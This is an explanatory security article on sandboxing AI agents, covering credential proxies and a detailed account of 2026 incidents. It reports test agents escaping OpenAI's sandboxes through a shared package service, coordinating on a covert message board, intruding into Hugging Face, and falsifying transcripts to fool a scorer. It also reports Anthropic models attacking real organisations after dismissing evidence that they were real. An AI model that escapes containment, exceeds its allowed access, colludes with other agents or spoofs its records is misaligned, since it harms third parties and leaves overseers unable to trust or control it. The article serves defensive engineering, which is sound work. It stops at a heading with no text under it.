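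A credential proxy is a trusted program that keeps the key outside the sandbox and adds it to the tool's requests on their way out. *Caging the Agents* includes one in its design, and Vercel and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2026) both offer one with their sandboxes. A proxy also makes keys easier to replace. With Cloudflare's version, the operator changes the key in one place and every later request uses the new one.

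Ghosh (2026), in *Tracekit Box*, describes an open-source system of this type built on Firecracker. Suppose a coding agent needs a token, a type of key, to read from GitHub, a site for storing code. The system works as follows:

1. The operator gives the token to Tracekit Box on the host, along with the only site and the only request header that may carry it. A header is a labelled line at the start of a web request.
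2. The microVM receives a random placeholder, which the agent puts in its request as though it were the token.
3. The microVM has no network card, so the request travels over vsock to a proxy on the host.
4. The proxy looks up GitHub's address itself and refuses addresses on private networks. It then asks a separate program, called the signer, to approve the connection and record the decision.
5. The proxy decrypts the request and checks the site and the header. If both match, it replaces the placeholder with the real token, encrypts the request again and sends it.

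The proxy can decrypt the request because software in the microVM trusts a certificate that Tracekit Box creates for that job. If GitHub's reply contains the token, the proxy removes it. If the agent puts the placeholder in any other header, the proxy blocks the request. By default, the proxy doesn't decrypt traffic to approved sites that need no secret, so the agent could send them the placeholder, but it would be useless there.

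If the signer allows a connection to a site that isn't on the approved list, the proxy holds it for up to two minutes instead of refusing it immediately, so that a person on the host can approve it. This is useful because it's hard to predict which sites a coding agent will need, but someone has to be there to answer.

Without a network card, the microVM also can't use DNS, the system that turns site names into addresses. Ghosh cites a September 2026 OpenAI report that a research agent in a training sandbox reached an outside chatbot through DNS, which the sandbox's network filter did not cover.

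### How well credential proxies work

Ghosh ran 13 scripted tests of Tracekit Box with real microVMs, and all passed. In one, a test server received the real secret while the microVM held only the placeholder. In another, the proxy blocked the same placeholder when it appeared in the wrong header. The proxy also blocked access to the cloud metadata address, where programs on a rented machine can often get that machine's credentials.

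The project also fuzzed the code that reads data from the microVM and from outside servers. It found and fixed nine bugs, six of them in the proxy. Four of the nine could have let all or part of a real secret reach the microVM or the wrong site. Ghosh considers the worst bug to be one that could have let the proxy send a secret to another site while recording only the approved one. These results are more informative than the 13 passes because they show that a credential proxy is complicated code that has to read hostile input. Moving the secrets out of the sandbox therefore also moves some of the risk to the proxy.

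Ghosh has not yet tested the system against a capable agent that is trying to escape, or measured how much the proxy slows requests. The first version also runs Firecracker without its jailer, which Ghosh calls the most important missing piece of defence in depth.

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) got similar results with a different product, a credential proxy made by their own company, Corvic. They searched places such as environment variables and files for secrets, and sent requests to outside services that repeat back whatever they receive. All 16 checks gave the expected result, including a successful request to GitHub with a token that the sandboxed code could not see.

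One connection in their test failed because the proxy put the key in a header, while the service expected it elsewhere in the request. Nothing leaked, but the tool didn't work. Operators can expect some set-up work of this kind for each new service. Both evaluations are small, and in each the developers tested their own system, so the results are better evidence that the idea works than that either product would withstand a determined attacker.

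Storing many secrets together also creates an attractive target. Kenney and colleagues cite the case of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets, which detected unauthorised access to its users' stored secrets in June 2024. It advised affected users to replace their secrets.

A proxy also doesn't limit what a tool can do with a secret. Kenney and colleagues scored eight risks on a scale up to 25, before and after adding their proxy. By their own judgement, the risk from a user pasting a secret into a chat fell from 25 to 4, but the risk from a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. *Aegis OS* (2026) gives the example of a GitHub token that works only with GitHub, which an agent could still use to copy private code into a public post there.

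The same limit would have applied to postmark-mcp. A proxy would have kept the Postmark key away from the tool, but would still have added the key to a request to send an email with a hidden recipient. The recipient check still belongs in the proxy, because the tool couldn't send email without going through it. Tracekit Box doesn't inspect what a tool sends to approved sites in this way. Vercel's filter can match a request's path and method, which would be enough to let a tool read from a service but not write to it. A read-only token, if the service offers one, is simpler and safer because the restriction holds even if the proxy fails.

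### Permissions that grow and routes that stay open

Few organisations achieve least privilege in practice. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis, in which accounts and services on several cloud platforms used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, 99.8% of which had more access than they needed. There is little reason to expect agents' tools to be much better, although these figures do not cover sandboxed tools.

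Permissions also tend to grow. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that tool servers request more access as they gain features and keep it after developers remove those features. Suppose the chart tool is allowed to contact a currency website to convert prices. If the team drops that feature a year later, the tool still works, so nobody has a reason to close the connection. Giving each exception an end date would help, because access nobody needs would expire, and if the tool still needed it, the operator would find out when the tool failed.

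The more rules there are, the harder they are to keep consistent. *Caging the Agents* found different software versions and security settings across its nine machines. Its list of authorised network destinations also needed regular updates, because large websites often change their addresses. Podala Narasimha lists inconsistent policies among the risks that remain even in a careful design. Strict rules also burden users, so *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring that burden and the number of wrongly refused requests, as well as the number of attacks stopped.

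An approved service can become a route out of the sandbox. Many coding agents need a package service, and some of these services fetch files from other sites on request. Ghosh warns that an agent could use the Go programming language's package service to pass data to an unapproved site. A shared credential for a package service adds another risk, as in the OpenAI case described in the next section. Most agents also have to send their working data to a language model, so the model's provider is always an approved destination. Network rules can't prevent these uses without also blocking the service. The operator can only keep the list of approved services short and limit the sensitive data in the sandbox.

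Network filters can also have flaws. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the security company AIR found one in Vercel Sandbox in October 2026 that could let an agent send data to unapproved destinations. The chart tool avoids most of these problems because it has no network connection to filter.

### Files that leave the sandbox

The chart file is the only thing meant to leave the sandbox. If the script is hostile, the attacker controls every byte of that file. Deleting the sandbox doesn't make the file safer, because a program outside will open it with its own permissions. *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026) describes research from July 2026 in which trusted programs outside a sandbox acted on files that an AI coding agent had written inside it.

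The operator knows what a chart file should look like, so strict checks are easy. The program that collects the chart should accept one ordinary file with the expected name, refuse links to other files, and reject anything much larger than 1 MB. It should also confirm that the file is in a plain image format such as PNG, because SVG, another common format for charts, can contain scripts that may run when a browser opens the file. A small file can expand into an enormous picture, so the program should check the image's dimensions before loading it.

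Even a valid PNG could exploit a bug in the software that displays it. For more protection, the operator can open the image in a second sandbox and save its pixels as a new file, much as Dangerzone does with suspicious documents. This adds some delay and is probably unnecessary if only the person who uploaded the spreadsheet will see the chart. It makes more sense when many people will open the chart or a program with broad access will process it.

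Text output can be dangerous even if no program runs it. If a script returns a summary of the spreadsheet, the model may follow instructions hidden in that summary. *Caging the Agents* labels all tool output as untrusted before the model reads it, but describes this as the weakest part of its design because it relies on the model to act on the label. The restrictions on files, network access and secrets still apply when the model ignores the label.

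Code is the hardest output to handle because people intend to run it. Tracekit Box returns an agent's changes as a patch, a list of edits to files, and the signer must approve each file before it writes any of them. It also requires explicit permission for changes to sensitive files, including those that control automatic builds or the agent's next run. These files are risky because other software may act on them before a person has read them.

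The approved code could still be harmful, so the project's example GitHub workflow also uses separate jobs to run the agent's code and to write to the repository. The first job has no secrets, and the second doesn't run any code from the repository. Neither the signer nor this separation ensures that an ordinary-looking edit is correct, so someone still has to review the patch.

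## Why to assume the sandbox can fail: OpenAI's evaluation environment in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their sandboxes, reached the internet and got into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had given each agent its own container and blocked direct connections to the internet. Both protections worked to some extent, but the agents got around them through a service OpenAI had set up to make installing software packages safer.

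The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that block dangerous hacking requests in its public products to measure the models' full abilities. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and less came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public. Most operators don't run agents like these, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon be about as capable.

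### A container for each run and one package service for all

OpenAI describes the environment in a technical report from August 2026. Each training or evaluation run had its own container, with tools such as a shell, Python and a browser. OpenAI controlled network access separately from the container. Depending on the work, some runs had no internet access, while others could browse or install packages within limits.

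Agents got packages from Artifactory, a JFrog program that stores packages and downloads new ones on request. OpenAI ran its own copy inside the research network so that containers didn't have to contact public registries such as npm. This arrangement is common and reasonable, and it often lets agents keep working when a public site is down.

But Artifactory itself needed internet access to download packages, and OpenAI gave many runs the same credential for it. So one service was connected both to the internet and to many containers that OpenAI wanted to keep apart. It was the kind of shared mechanism that Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to minimise.

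### How the layers failed

The separation between runs failed first. On May 12, an agent that was missing a file for a training task left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, which gradually turned Artifactory into a message board. The shared credential already let them write files, so they didn't need to exploit a flaw. A separate credential for each run would at least have made each note easier to trace to the agent that wrote it.

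By May 26, agents had also found a flaw that let them reach the internet through Artifactory. Others used WebCache, a service meant to let some runs read web content under central rules. They found login tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and used the tokens to create files on Hugging Face through WebCache.

The sandbox failed on July 9, during the ExploitGym tests. One agent gained full control of the virtual machine its sandbox ran on, and a second agent did the same later that night. When the second agent tried to connect to the internet, OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. Defence in depth had worked up to this point, because a second layer stopped the agent after it defeated the first. The agent then reached the internet through Artifactory, which the network controls allowed it to contact.

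The block on direct traffic worked, but it covered only one of the routes out. An operator's list of what a sandbox can reach should therefore include everything each approved service can reach. For the chart tool this list can be empty, since its libraries are already in the container image. A coding agent usually needs a package service, but the operator can fill that service with approved packages in advance and cut off the service's internet access. The agent may then have to wait when it needs a new package.

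On July 19, agents also escaped from one of the containers that ran Artifactory. They used a publicly known Linux kernel flaw that was still present on that machine. As with Copy Fail, the container shared its kernel with the host, so the agents gained control of the host and then spread through the connected systems.

### Four warnings and what followed

Staff or monitoring tools at OpenAI noticed signs of trouble four times before the company understood what was happening.

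| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board |
| June 27 | A security tool reported a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to see which ones answer | Responders traced it to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
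| July 4–5 | The agents' heavy traffic made Artifactory unavailable, and a monitoring alert followed | OpenAI took Artifactory offline, rebuilt it and restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7 |
| July 19 | A security tool reported unusual identity-related calls linked to Artifactory | OpenAI stopped ExploitGym and, a day later, connected the activity to the break-in at Hugging Face |

The June alert was probably the best chance to prevent the attack. According to OpenAI, the responders worked out that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. Agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the day before, and they kept it until July 5. OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff let the run continue. One possible reason is that a port sweep looks fairly normal in a test of hacking ability, though it would be much harder to excuse if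 it came from the chart tool.

After the outage, responders found an administrator-level break-in that had left behind an account no employee had created and plugins that could run commands. They removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator access, and reported it to JFrog. These repairs were sensible, but OpenAI writes that it did not yet understand what the message board and the internet access meant for containment. Agents were back on the internet early on July 8, and by that evening they had built a new message board that didn't need the old credential.

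On July 19, responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, according to OpenAI's timeline, the agents took control of a host and read 956 secrets from a cloud store, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring sensors. By then, the break-in at Hugging Face had been over for six days.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate, partly because the company learned of the break-in about a week late. That judgement is fair overall, but the monitoring tools did raise alarms about network traffic, a failed service and unusual account activity. People had useful information by June 27, and the larger failure was how they handled it. OpenAI accepts that some early signs could have led to an earlier response.

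### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's first measures, on July 20, were to block ExploitGym completely, move all work in this research environment into microVMs, and initially deny the microVMs all outbound network access. It also cut the environment off from Artifactory and later removed Artifactory from it. Five days later, it stopped all training and use of the research model.

OpenAI's longer-term plan assumes that any single sandbox, service or machine may fail. It has several parts:

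- **Virtual machines:** High-risk or untrusted code must run in a sandbox based on a virtual machine, which should contain a kernel flaw like the one on July 19.
- **Two network layers:** One set of controls works at the sandbox and a separate set works in the wider cluster. OpenAI is also trying to prevent programs from changing their own network limits, because agents had created new public entry points to part of its infrastructure on July 19.
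- **Host sensors:** More sensors on the host watch for unusual activity, such as a program gaining new privileges.
- **Tripwires:** These are decoys, such as a fake password, that no legitimate program has any reason to touch. Any use of one is a strong sign of trouble.
- **Rapid shutdown:** New tools will let responders stop every run of a particular test, or every agent of a particular type, at once.

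OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach. This most directly addresses the route the agents took, because a stronger sandbox connected to the same package service would have left that route open.

Staff also have a stricter rule for alarms about what a model is thinking or doing. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, they should pause the work. On June 27, the run continued even though responders had confirmed that the activity was real. OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how well it would catch a different one.

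OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, describes a move to offline environments. OpenAI has kept testing the new defences by having its strongest models attack them. The models' results included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between tasks that should have been isolated. OpenAI then strengthened its defences and resumed training. These results are good reason to test a sandbox before relying on it and to expect that even a hardened one may have flaws.

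The move offline matches outside advice. Alspach (2026), in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, reported that security experts thought the most capable models might need a testing environment with no outside connection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes sandboxes as one protection alongside model training, safeguards that block dangerous requests, and monitoring. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI now monitors all internal model use that involves tools.

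### Records that the agents falsified

Investigators usually reconstruct an incident from records, so it matters whether the code under investigation could have changed them. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that some of OpenAI's agents had changed such records. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, which record an agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results.

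Many agents had tasks that were probably impossible. They soon found a way to produce the expected answers without solving the tasks, but their reasoning shows they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI's scorer did not make this check, but the agents put a lot of effort into fooling it, and some developed a way to run one command while the transcript showed another.

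At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those examined, contained falsified tool calls. In one, the recorded command should have printed "REAL", but the recorded result was "SPOOFTEST". All the cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests like this one. The steps the agents had to take to set up the deception also remained visible in the transcripts.

OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its scorers and monitors use, but Wijk and colleagues found false results in transcripts that OpenAI had given them. Both could be true if the scorers and monitors use records other than those transcripts, but neither report explains the discrepancy.

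OpenAI limited the independent investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, so it did not cover the July 19 escape. Its scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. Most of the transcripts were missing small parts, in some cases because a container had restarted.

There was also too much material for Wijk and colleagues to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it, although the same model had taken part in the incident. They caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them. More subtle falsification could easily have escaped notice, so 7% is best read as a minimum for these transcripts. The figure is also weak evidence about OpenAI's agents in general, because the investigators studied mostly agents that had used the message board.

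Some agents considered editing the log files inside their own containers, but concluded that those files were "not source of truth". They were right, and operators should make sure the same is true of their own systems. If the only record of a chart job is a log inside its container, a hostile script can falsely log that it read one file, saved one image and finished normally. Programs outside the sandbox should record how long the job ran, which connections it attempted and how large its output was, and send these records immediately to append-only storage.

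The monitoring system's credentials also need to be out of reach, since agents obtained some of OpenAI's on July 19. Logs from inside the sandbox are still worth keeping because they may show what a tool was trying to do, and they can be compared with the host's records. If the tool's log shows no network use but the host recorded a connection attempt, the mismatch is a warning sign.

### Anthropic's open connection

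A boundary can also fail without anyone attacking it. After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

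A configuration mistake in the environment of a testing partner, Irregular, had left the internet connection open, so the models didn't have to break out of anything. Anthropic had told them in its instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Neither company knew about the mistake, and the first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the activity either.

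The earliest of these three incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. A letter from the office of US Rep. Casar argues that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The criticism seems fair for the monitoring Anthropic had at the time, because Anthropic began searching only after another company reported a similar failure.

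The first search also overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic reported in September. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. Reviewing records afterwards is worthwhile, but here it came months after the harm and took a second attempt.

Anthropic lists several checks that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. The simplest is to test every possible path to the internet before the work begins. For the chart tool, the connection test described earlier would cover most of these paths, and the operator could run it automatically after every configuration change. Live monitoring of the test logs would also have helped.

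In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. In September, it judged the models more harshly, concluding that they had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems they were attacking were real, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It still believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents.

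The September assessment also reports that Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run. They would have missed the most worrying incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. They caught the other incidents, and separate monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour. A plain network log would also have helped, because it would have shown connections to public addresses whatever the model wrote about them.

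Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had depended mostly on one protection, which was setting up the test environment correctly. It has since moved its high-risk tests to stronger sandboxes and added a program that blocks escape attempts before a tool call runs. It also requires a check of the sandbox before every evaluation. When Anthropic reviewed recent tests in its own sandboxes, it found more configuration mistakes that models had used, so such mistakes are evidently common even at a company that is looking for them. None of those it found had led to harm outside the sandboxes.

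### What a strong sandbox still achieves

Virtual machines can also fail. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) cites an August 2026 test in which a model escaped an ordinary virtual machine, and the tester blamed "too much attack surface".

This is a good reason to use a smaller virtual machine, such as a Firecracker microVM, rather than give up on virtual machines. Stacklok's *Your AI agent doesn’t deserve root access*, a software company's argument for using microVMs, points out that code that controls the guest still needs a flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine to escape. It calls this a "substantially higher bar" than finding a kernel flaw.

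That argument holds up fairly well. An attacker who needs a rare flaw has to spend more time looking for it, and monitoring may detect the failed attempts. Installing updates promptly makes the search harder still. The kernel flaw that agents used on July 19 was public, so they only had to adapt an existing attack to the machine. But the same agents found several previously unknown flaws in Artifactory within a few weeks, which suggests that AI is making such discoveries easier. An operator should therefore expect a strong sandbox to make escapes rarer, but still plan for one.

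The July attack also passed through a sandbox whose isolation apparently did not fail. Agents took over an application that a customer of Modal, which rents out sandboxes, had left open to anyone on the internet. Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* states that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way". According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, said the same. OpenAI, which could check its agents' records, also reports that they ran code only inside the customer's container and did not compromise Modal's platform.

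This protected Modal's other customers but not Hugging Face, because the customer's container could connect to the internet and the agents used it as a base for their attack. They therefore had little reason to break out of it, so the case is weak evidence of how well Modal's isolation would resist a serious attempt. Modal advises customers to require a login for anything they expose to the internet and to allow only the outbound connections they need. Without outbound access, the container would have been far less useful to the agents.

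### The arithmetic of layers

A simple calculation shows both why several layers help and why they can disappoint. Suppose that an operator has a sandbox and a separate network block. In a given year, the sandbox has a 1% chance of failing and the network block has a 5% chance. These numbers are only examples, since nobody knows the true ones. If the two failures are independent, the chance that both happen is:

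0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 0.05%

That is one chance in 2,000, which is 20 times better than the sandbox alone. But the two layers may share a weakness, such as a kernel that both depend on or an administrator account that can turn both off. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance of a shared cause that defeats both layers at once. Otherwise, they fail independently as before. The total is now:

0.005 + (0.995 × 0.0005) = 0.0054975, or about 0.55%

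The shared cause makes a complete failure 11 times more likely. It also limits how much another layer can help. If the operator adds a third layer that has a 10% chance of failing on its own, but the shared cause would defeat it too, the chance of complete failure falls only to about 0.505%. Reducing the chance of the shared cause from 0.5% to 0.1% would help much more, lowering the total for the original two layers to about 0.15%.

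In OpenAI's case, Artifactory was a shared weakness of this kind. OpenAI wanted to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet, and both aims depended on Artifactory, which every agent could reach. To be independent, two network layers should ideally run on different machines and use different administrator accounts. A different person should also check each layer's settings, because someone who misunderstands a rule may make the same mistake in both.

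The calculation also treats failure as a matter of chance, whereas attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.05% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 39% after 1,000 attempts and more than 99% after 10,000. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. Real attempts are not independent, because they all fail if there is no flaw to find. But once one agent finds a flaw, others can copy the method, as OpenAI's agents did through their message board.

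Adding a person to approve risky actions doesn't remove the problem. Anthropic reported in a May 2026 post that users approved about 93% of its coding agent's permission requests, and paid less attention as the requests piled up. It noted that "any probabilistic defense has a non-zero miss rate", and argued for firm limits on what an agent can reach. Those limits can fail too, as Anthropic's own open connection showed two months later.

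An operator can also limit the damage from a sandbox failure. If 200 chart jobs share a host, one escape could expose 200 customers' spreadsheets. With 20 jobs per host, it would expose only 20, provided the host holds no keys to other machines. Smaller groups cost more to run and give an attacker more hosts to try, but they make the worst outcome much smaller, and the operator can see that benefit without knowing how likely an escape is.

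## Hugging Face's dataset workers: an intrusion and how it was noticed

The agents that escaped OpenAI's tests in July 2026 entered Hugging Face by uploading datasets made to abuse its dataset workers. These programs read and convert the datasets people upload so that visitors can preview or search the data without downloading it. Any service that opens its users' files faces a similar risk, whether or not it runs AI agents.

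### How a dataset can run code

A dataset worker has to interpret datasets in many formats, and an upload can include a configuration file that specifies which files to load and how to read them. The more options such a file has, the closer it gets to being a program. A spreadsheet formula, for example, is a small program, and software that calculates it is following instructions from whoever wrote the spreadsheet.

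Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) describes two flaws that let a dataset run code on a worker. The company published a longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, on July 27, 2026. According to Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, the later account makes clear that only one of the flaws ran code. The other made the worker return the contents of its own files, which was still serious because it could expose the worker's passwords and keys.

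Hugging Face had a list of approved web addresses that datasets could load data from, and it blocked the agents' early attempts to reach internal addresses. But the list didn't apply to files on the worker itself, so the agents switched to those. OpenAI's block on direct internet traffic had the same weakness.

The chart tool could easily have this problem too. Suppose the operator runs the chart script in a sandbox, but the web service first opens the spreadsheet to show the user a preview. A hostile spreadsheet would then reach a program with access to every customer's files before the sandbox starts, so the preview needs to run in a sandbox too.

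### From one worker to other clusters

According to OpenAI, its agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production dataset workers. They rarely needed another software flaw after that. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) divides the intrusion into 12 steps, and in ten of them the agents read something they could already reach. Delinea sells tools for managing credentials, so it has a reason to stress this, but trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* reaches much the same conclusion.

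Each worker kept cloud keys and a fixed database password in its environment variables, though converting files requires neither. Hugging Face could have split the job between a sandbox that receives one dataset and returns the converted version, and a separate program that holds the password and saves the result. The same flaws would then have exposed little more than the attacker's own dataset.

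The workers could contact the cloud metadata address, which gave the agents the credentials of the node (a machine in the Kubernetes cluster). Blocking that address would have prevented this. The agents then gained the access of a storage driver, a program that connects disks to containers. Its account could create containers anywhere in the cluster, and no rule rejected containers with full access to the host. The agents created one and gained root on the node. Narrower permissions for the driver or a cluster-wide rule against such containers would have stopped them from doing so.

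The agents could use the cluster's normal controls to start a new container with fewer restrictions, so they didn't have to break out of the worker's container. Running the workers in gVisor would not by itself have prevented this step.

From the node, the agents read the cluster's stored secrets, including one entry that held 136 keys. Splitting the keys into separate entries, each readable only by the program that needed it, would have exposed far fewer. trackr.live points out that encrypting the stored secrets would not have helped, because Kubernetes decrypts them for any account with permission to read them.

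One of the 136 keys belonged to an internal connector that Hugging Face used across several clusters, with full administrator rights on each. According to Delinea, the agents used it to become administrators of two clusters within one second, and reached most of the others that had the same setting. OpenAI describes narrower access, with administrator-level rights on one connected cluster and a privileged container in another. In either case, a separate key for each cluster, with limited rights, would have made it much harder to move between clusters.

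Another of the keys let machines join the company's private network, and the agents used it to enrol devices 181 times. A single-use key would have allowed only one enrolment. The agents also took a signing key, which let them create valid identity tokens. Unlike a stolen token, which eventually expires, a stolen signing key works until every service stops trusting it. Operators can keep such a key in a separate signing service, but trackr.live warns that the service must also check what it signs, because otherwise an attacker can request tokens from it.

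### What the agents did not reach

Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's summary of the damage. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to contain challenges and solutions from ExploitGym, the test they were taking, and from a similar test called CyberGym. The only customer records they read were technical details of search queries. The intrusion did not affect other public models, datasets, packages or Spaces, which are small applications that users host on the site.

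The figure of five datasets counts only customer content. OpenAI reports that the agents also downloaded four private code repositories. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, a September investigation based on public evidence, adds that the agents searched Hugging Face's Slack for information about their test.

Several restrictions held, and Delinea argues that they limited the damage without anyone having to notice the attack:

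- The node's cloud permissions did not allow any of the changes that the agents tried to make.
- The cloud provider refused 84 operations on stored credentials and encryption keys.
- The site's main database accepted connections only from approved addresses, so the agents could not reach it.
- The agents gained write access to some internal code and proposed a change, but rules on what the automatic build system may run stopped them from taking it over.

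The agents' caution may also have helped. Adrien Carreira, who worked on the technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agents made every destructive request to the cloud provider as a dry run, which tests whether a request would succeed without carrying it out. An ordinary criminal might not have been so careful, but the permissions would have blocked those requests anyway, which makes them the more reliable protection.

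### Why single events looked like noise

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions and sorted them into about 6,280 groups. The actions run from July 9 to July 13 and include the agents' preparations on other companies' systems. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that Hugging Face later corrected its wording on this point to say that the recorded campaign lasted about four and a half days and that the agents spent about two and a half of those inside the company's systems.

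Most of the actions failed. Delinea counted only 271, about 1.5%, in the phases when the agents moved through the internal systems. A random sample of 100 actions would probably have included only one or two of those. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company as writing that the successful path "was hidden inside the noise" of thousands of failures.

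Dataset workers also produce many failed jobs and odd errors in normal use, because strangers upload broken files. Many of the agents' later actions used valid credentials, so login checks would not have flagged them. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents sent commands and data through well-known public services and through datasets on Hugging Face itself. A filter for suspicious websites would be unlikely to block that traffic.

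Correlation means linking events that involve the same machine, account or credential. Suppose a worker reads a file of credentials. Ten minutes later, somebody uses one of those credentials from an address outside the company, and then an unfamiliar device joins the private network. Each event could have an innocent explanation, but it is harder to find one that covers all three.

### The alert that did not wake anyone

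Hugging Face collects telemetry, or records of process, network and account activity. A language model sorts the unusual events to separate real threats from everyday noise. In its July 16 disclosure, the company wrote that it had discovered the intrusion by correlating several signals.

The later account is less flattering. As Delinea quotes it, signals came from tools that watch programs as they run and from a central system that collects security logs. Hugging Face's AI tools combined these signals into a coherent picture of an attack, but the company "failed to correctly raise the alert's criticality" and did not page the staff on call. noze instead describes combining the signals as the missing step. Delinea's version is more convincing because it quotes the company directly, and trackr.live reads the account the same way.

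Those two sources are broad categories, and according to trackr.live, Hugging Face does not say whether reading the stored secrets raised an alert. Elastic's list of what to watch for on a similar system suggests the likely signals, including a worker that starts a command shell or a download program, a process that collects credentials, later use of those credentials, and connections to unusual destinations. Elastic sells rules that detect these events and drew up the list after the attack, so the list is weak evidence of what Hugging Face's tools flagged.

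The published dates give only an upper limit on how long detection took. The agents entered on Saturday, July 11, and Hugging Face cut off their access on Monday, July 13. The company wrote on Thursday that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests that people began to respond on Monday. The automatic alert may have come much earlier. Times given by Delinea and noze show how much happened on the Saturday alone:

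| Time on July 11 (UTC) | What the agents had gained |
|---|---|
| 10:10 | The credential that Kubernetes gives each worker |
| 19:53 | Root on a node |
| 19:59 | Access to an internal database |
| 20:23–21:32 | The cluster's stored secrets, including the 136 keys |
| 21:23 | Access to the company's private network |
| 22:43 | Administrator rights on other clusters |

More than twelve hours passed between the first and last rows, but the attacker went from gaining root on a node to controlling other clusters in less than three. Someone alerted on Saturday afternoon could probably have kept the intrusion to the workers. By midnight, it would have been too late to protect the other clusters. Even an accurate alert is nearly useless against an attack this fast if nobody reads it until Monday.

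Hugging Face says it has since improved its alerts so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. This may be its most valuable monitoring change, because the earlier system had already found the attack. The case is good evidence that a language model can help find a real intrusion among weak signals. But one success doesn't show how often such a system raises false alarms, and staff who get too many will start to ignore them.

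Alerts can also stop while an attack continues. Amazon's GuardDuty can report the use of a machine's credentials from outside Amazon's cloud, but according to trackr.live, it may learn to treat continued activity from the same place as normal. A responder should therefore investigate the first alert fully and not assume the problem is gone because the alerts have stopped.

### Removing the agents and repairing the system

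Hugging Face fixed both flaws in its dataset processing and rebuilt the compromised machines. Deleting the agents' containers would not have been enough, because the agents had set up self-restarting copies on 11 nodes. The company also wiped and rebuilt one of its core clusters as a precaution.

Replacing credentials was a much bigger job. According to Delinea, Hugging Face replaced all the keys and passwords its infrastructure used, including those on clusters the agents had never entered. This was sensible because many of the keys were long-lived and some worked in several places, which made it hard to prove which ones were safe. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI called on July 20 to ask for help revoking some exposed Hugging Face credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

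Other repairs dealt with the excess privileges. Hugging Face blocked the cloud metadata address for all its containers and set stricter rules on which containers a cluster accepts. It also shut down the shared connector and began rebuilding it. It is tightening its checks on where requests come from and adding tools that flag a token used from an unexpected place. Such checks would have been useful in July, when the agents used a node's credentials from outside the company's network.

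### The models that refused to help

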